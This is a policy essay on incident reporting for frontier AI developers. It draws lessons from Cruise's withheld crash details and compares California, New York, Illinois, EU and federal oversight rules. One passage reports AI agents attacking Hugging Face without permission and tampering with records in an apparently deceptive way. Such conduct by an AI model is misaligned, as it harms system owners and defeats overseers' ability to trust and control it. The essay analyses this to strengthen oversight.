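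The commission fined Cruise the legal maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the company withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered to pay $75,000 (IoT World Today, *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*).

The three fines add up to about $2.1 million. Losing the permit probably did much more damage, because Cruise could no longer run its driverless service in its home state. In December 2023 the company cut 24% of its staff, and 11 employees involved in the briefings left.

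### Which check would have caught it

So many people at Cruise already knew about the problem that a better way to escalate it internally would have made little difference. No one at the company was responsible for making sure that regulators knew too. Cruise had given a paralegal the main responsibility for preparing and filing crash reports, with little oversight from its lawyers.

Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior engineer or chief safety officer, together with a regulatory lawyer, approve each report before filing. This control is the most likely to have caught the omission on the first day, because the engineer would have known about the dragging and the lawyer should have known that the form asked what happened after the crash. Both could have watched the video to the end and compared it with the report.

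After each briefing, someone at Cruise should have written down what the officials had been told and compared it with what the company knew. Senior managers never held such a review. If they had, they would have learned that most of the officials hadn't asked about the dragging, a strong sign that the officials hadn't seen it.

Internal audit would have been too slow to correct a report due within a day, but it might have found the weakness in Cruise's reporting beforehand. When Cruise later reviewed its other crash reports, it found four that also lacked necessary details about the driving system or the incident. Cruise probably filed them before October 2023, judging by their report numbers. An auditor who compared a sample of reports with the videos might have found one of them, and Cruise could then have changed how it wrote reports before the serious crash.

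NHTSA found the omission by watching a video it had requested, according to its announcement of the consent order. Having the video allowed the agency to check the company's written account. The equivalent for a frontier developer would be the original transcripts of what its agents did, and a regulator would need the right to request them and staff who could interpret them.

### What the law now requires

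Frontier developers have, or will soon have, reporting duties in several places. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU has its AI Act and an accompanying voluntary code.

| Law | Who is covered | What the company must provide | Deadlines and penalties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
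| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for those with annual revenue over $500 million | Safety framework, a transparency report for each new model, quarterly risk summaries and incident reports | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or be seriously injured; up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Registration, safety framework and incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours; up to $1 million for a first violation | January 2027 |
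| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, transparency reports and independent audits | Framework update and audit every year | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties for the models that pose the greatest risks | Technical documentation; under the code, also a framework, model reports and incident reports | First incident report within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

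The New York figures come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the date for the Illinois audits comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). For California, the revenue threshold comes from ZwillGen, and the reporting deadlines and fines come from Secure Privacy.

The EU's maximum fine is far larger than California's for a big company. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined 3% of that, or $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. A state could punish several violations at once, but a company of that size might still regard $1 million as a small cost.

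The systems also differ in who sees the information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California requires companies to publish details about their models, whereas similar EU rules require them to disclose information directly to regulators. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that companies may redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. A regulator can ask about confidential details that a company may redact from a public document.

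Illinois comes closest to requiring the checks that Cruise lacked. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) explains that the state's law sets rules on auditors' access to information and on how companies keep and publish audit results. How useful these audits are will depend largely on whether auditors examine original records or only the company's descriptions of them.

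Under Commitment 8 of the EU code, a signatory must document who is responsible for checking its risk management, and its board must receive the results. Gomez and colleagues note that the code does not specify whether an internal audit unit or someone else does the work. Cruise's inquiry found that "There was no captain of the ship", and a written assignment would at least have shown who was in charge. But a company could satisfy the wording by giving the job to someone with little independence.

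Companies may also need a clearer duty to correct what they have already said. NHTSA requires companies to update a crash report by the 15th of the month after they receive material new information. Under a similar rule for risk reports, Anthropic would have disclosed the gap in its biological weapons filters about three months earlier.

### Compliance so far

There is little evidence yet on how well these laws work. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect, and the EU couldn't fine providers of general-purpose models until August.

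*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the most detailed study of SB 53's implementation. It explains that the law is meant to solve a timing problem. If legislators act too soon, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait for better evidence, people may be harmed in the meantime. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies a role in checking it. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned before the law passed.

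Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a critical first step, but think California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure the state gets enough information about serious incidents. Their study is mainly a guide to implementing the law, so it is better evidence of what remains to be done than of how many companies comply.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI issued fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The timing suggests the laws had some effect. But the institute said the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who decides.

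Critics doubt that disclosure is enough. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the act, SB 53, makes companies disclose what they intend to do, but good governance requires proof that they have done it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) similarly objects that the state has no systematic way to find out whether a company has broken its own framework, and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

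An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law did not include this requirement. If Illinois keeps to its timetable, its audits will start two years before California's would have.

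#### The incident that didn't count

The attack on Hugging Face, an early test of incident reporting under SB 53, showed that the law's definition of an incident matters more than its reporting deadline. OpenAI told the public a day after it traced the attack to its own agents, well within California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour reporting deadlines.

But *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report. According to National Law Review, a critical safety incident can be a loss of control that causes death or injury. It can also be a model's deceptive behaviour, if that behaviour gets around the developer's controls and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the attack. The agents' tampering with records looks deceptive, but someone would also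 have to show that it materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

Regulators will miss many useful warnings if the law requires reports only after someone is hurt or when a catastrophe has become more likely. Aviation and road safety regulators learn a lot from less serious events. But if companies had to report every agent that broke a rule in a test, the state might receive thousands of reports, too many to read. A reasonable middle course would be to require a report whenever a model gets into someone else's systems without permission, whatever the damage. Companies could apply that rule without having to judge whether a catastrophe had become more likely.

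California may be moving in this direction. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations for the state, rather than each company, to decide minimum standards. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and have their models tested independently during training and development as well as after release. The state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

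These proposals would address several of SB 53's weaknesses, especially its neglect of accidents in internal tests, but they are only recommendations. California has already passed two laws to prepare for more auditing. SB 813 starts work on standards for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering audits.

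AEI takes a more favourable view of the existing laws and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) adds that modest laws close to existing industry practice have passed while more demanding ones have failed. Both arguments support SB 53 as a sensible first law, but the Hugging Face case suggests that it can't substitute for an inspection.

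### Voluntary access and compulsory demands in Washington

The federal government has mostly asked for information rather than required it. An executive order signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, but the administration dropped that version after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order also bars agencies from requiring a licence or advance approval for AI products.

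Under the order, federal agencies would develop classified tests, and the National Security Agency would decide which models were advanced enough to be covered. With early access, officials might find a dangerous cyber capability before criminals did, and could warn hospitals or power companies. But a company can decline to take part, and an official who finds a problem can't use the order to block the model's release.

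The framework for this testing was still unpublished on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to release it. The signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret but wanted to see the standards, requirements and procedures.

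The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to provide information. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer-protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

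| | The June order | The FTC's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company refuse? | Yes | Only by challenging the demand, with the risk that a court enforces it |
| When do officials get involved? | Before a model's release | Mostly after something has gone wrong |
| What are they looking for? | Dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity | Unfair or deceptive business practices |
| What can they do about a problem? | Warn others and try to persuade the company | Seek orders or, in some cases, money |

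Neither the officials who see a model early nor the FTC is a good substitute for a safety regulator. Those officials have little power over the model, and the FTC looks for unfair or deceptive conduct rather than dangerous models. The FTC's approach could also discourage companies from making precise safety promises. Investigators can compare such promises with a company's conduct, so its lawyers may advise it to promise less.

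A federal audit law could combine early access with legal authority. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes growing support among politicians, companies and campaigners for outside assessment, but warns that tests that measure what assessors want to know are still hard to design. Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

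Safety advocates considered Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording wasn't precise enough. If a federal law let anyone act as an evaluator and overrode California's register, companies could have more freedom to choose a lenient auditor than they would under state law. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

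### Secrecy and public checks

Publishing everything about a safety test would be reckless, because it could show attackers where a model's protections are weak or let a developer train its next model to pass the test. Companies may also give officials trade secrets that they would refuse to share if the information were going to be published. These are good reasons to keep test questions, known weaknesses and model weights confidential.

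Those reasons are much weaker when applied to the rules of the process. An attacker gains little from knowing which agency runs a test, how many days it has, or who is told about a bad result. The public needs this information to judge whether the government is doing its job, and smaller developers need it too. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories argued that a framework shared only with the largest AI companies could help those companies entrench their position.

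When part of a document has to stay secret, a regulator could receive the full version and tell the public whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's conclusions. METR already does something similar in its reviews. The public would still have to trust the regulator, but officials have less reason than the company to hide an embarrassing result. California's attorney general will publish anonymised annual reports based on whistleblowers' disclosures, so readers may not be able to tell which company had the problem.

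### Close contact and capture

Regulators who rarely talk to developers will write bad rules. They need to know how a model is trained, which tests are possible and what an incident report means. Quinn Emanuel advised Cruise to treat its regulators as partners, which was good advice for a company that had treated them as opponents.

But officials can become too sympathetic to the companies they oversee, particularly if they hope to work for them. Few people understand frontier AI policy, and they change jobs often. The Carnegie study lists contributors who, after finishing their work on it, moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Nothing suggests that these jobs influenced the study. Still, the people who write about the rules, the people who apply them and the people who have to follow them increasingly come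 from the same small group.

To guard against this, governments could publish records of their meetings with companies, require a waiting period before an official takes a job with a company they have overseen, and pay enough to keep good staff. Hiring only people who have never worked with AI companies wouldn't solve the problem, because those officials couldn't challenge a company's technical answers.

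It also helps to have more than one regulator. The DMV found out about the dragging because another agency had seen the full video and mentioned it. If Cruise had answered to only one office, and that office had a bad internet connection, the omission might have lasted longer. Companies fairly complain that several sets of rules mean more paperwork, and a single federal law could reduce it. Congress could standardise the forms and deadlines but still let more than one authority receive the reports and ask questions.

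### Legal exposure and candour

If a company reports an accident in detail, plaintiffs may use the report against it in a lawsuit. Its lawyers will be tempted to file the shortest report the law allows, and engineers may stop writing down their doubts. This is a serious problem for AI safety, because early reports are most useful when they include guesses about what went wrong, and some of those guesses will be mistaken.

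Regulators could agree not to punish a company for an honest mistake in a prompt first report, provided the company corrected it. Courts and anyone who was harmed would still have access to the underlying facts. Companies might say they would be more open if regulators promised not to punish them at all, but that would be a worse rule, because a company could then report a reckless decision and escape the consequences.

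The Cruise settlement shows the value and the limits of rewarding cooperation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California gave Cruise credit for publishing its inquiry, sharing some legally privileged documents and making witnesses available. But Cruise offered to cooperate only after learning of the government's investigation. Leniency at that stage encourages companies to help once they have been caught, but does much less to encourage them to report an incident promptly, as Cruise should have done by phone on the afternoon of 3 October.

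To encourage that call, the penalty for reporting late has to be much larger than the penalty for reporting at once. The utilities commission's $7,500 a day was the right kind of penalty, because it grew with the delay, but it was far too small to influence a company backed by General Motors. A frontier developer facing a possible lawsuit for hundreds of millions of dollars might likewise stay silent and accept a $1 million fine. Regulators could make silence much less attractive by setting penalties that rise each day and depend on the company's revenue, and by substantially reducing them for companies that report before anyone asks.
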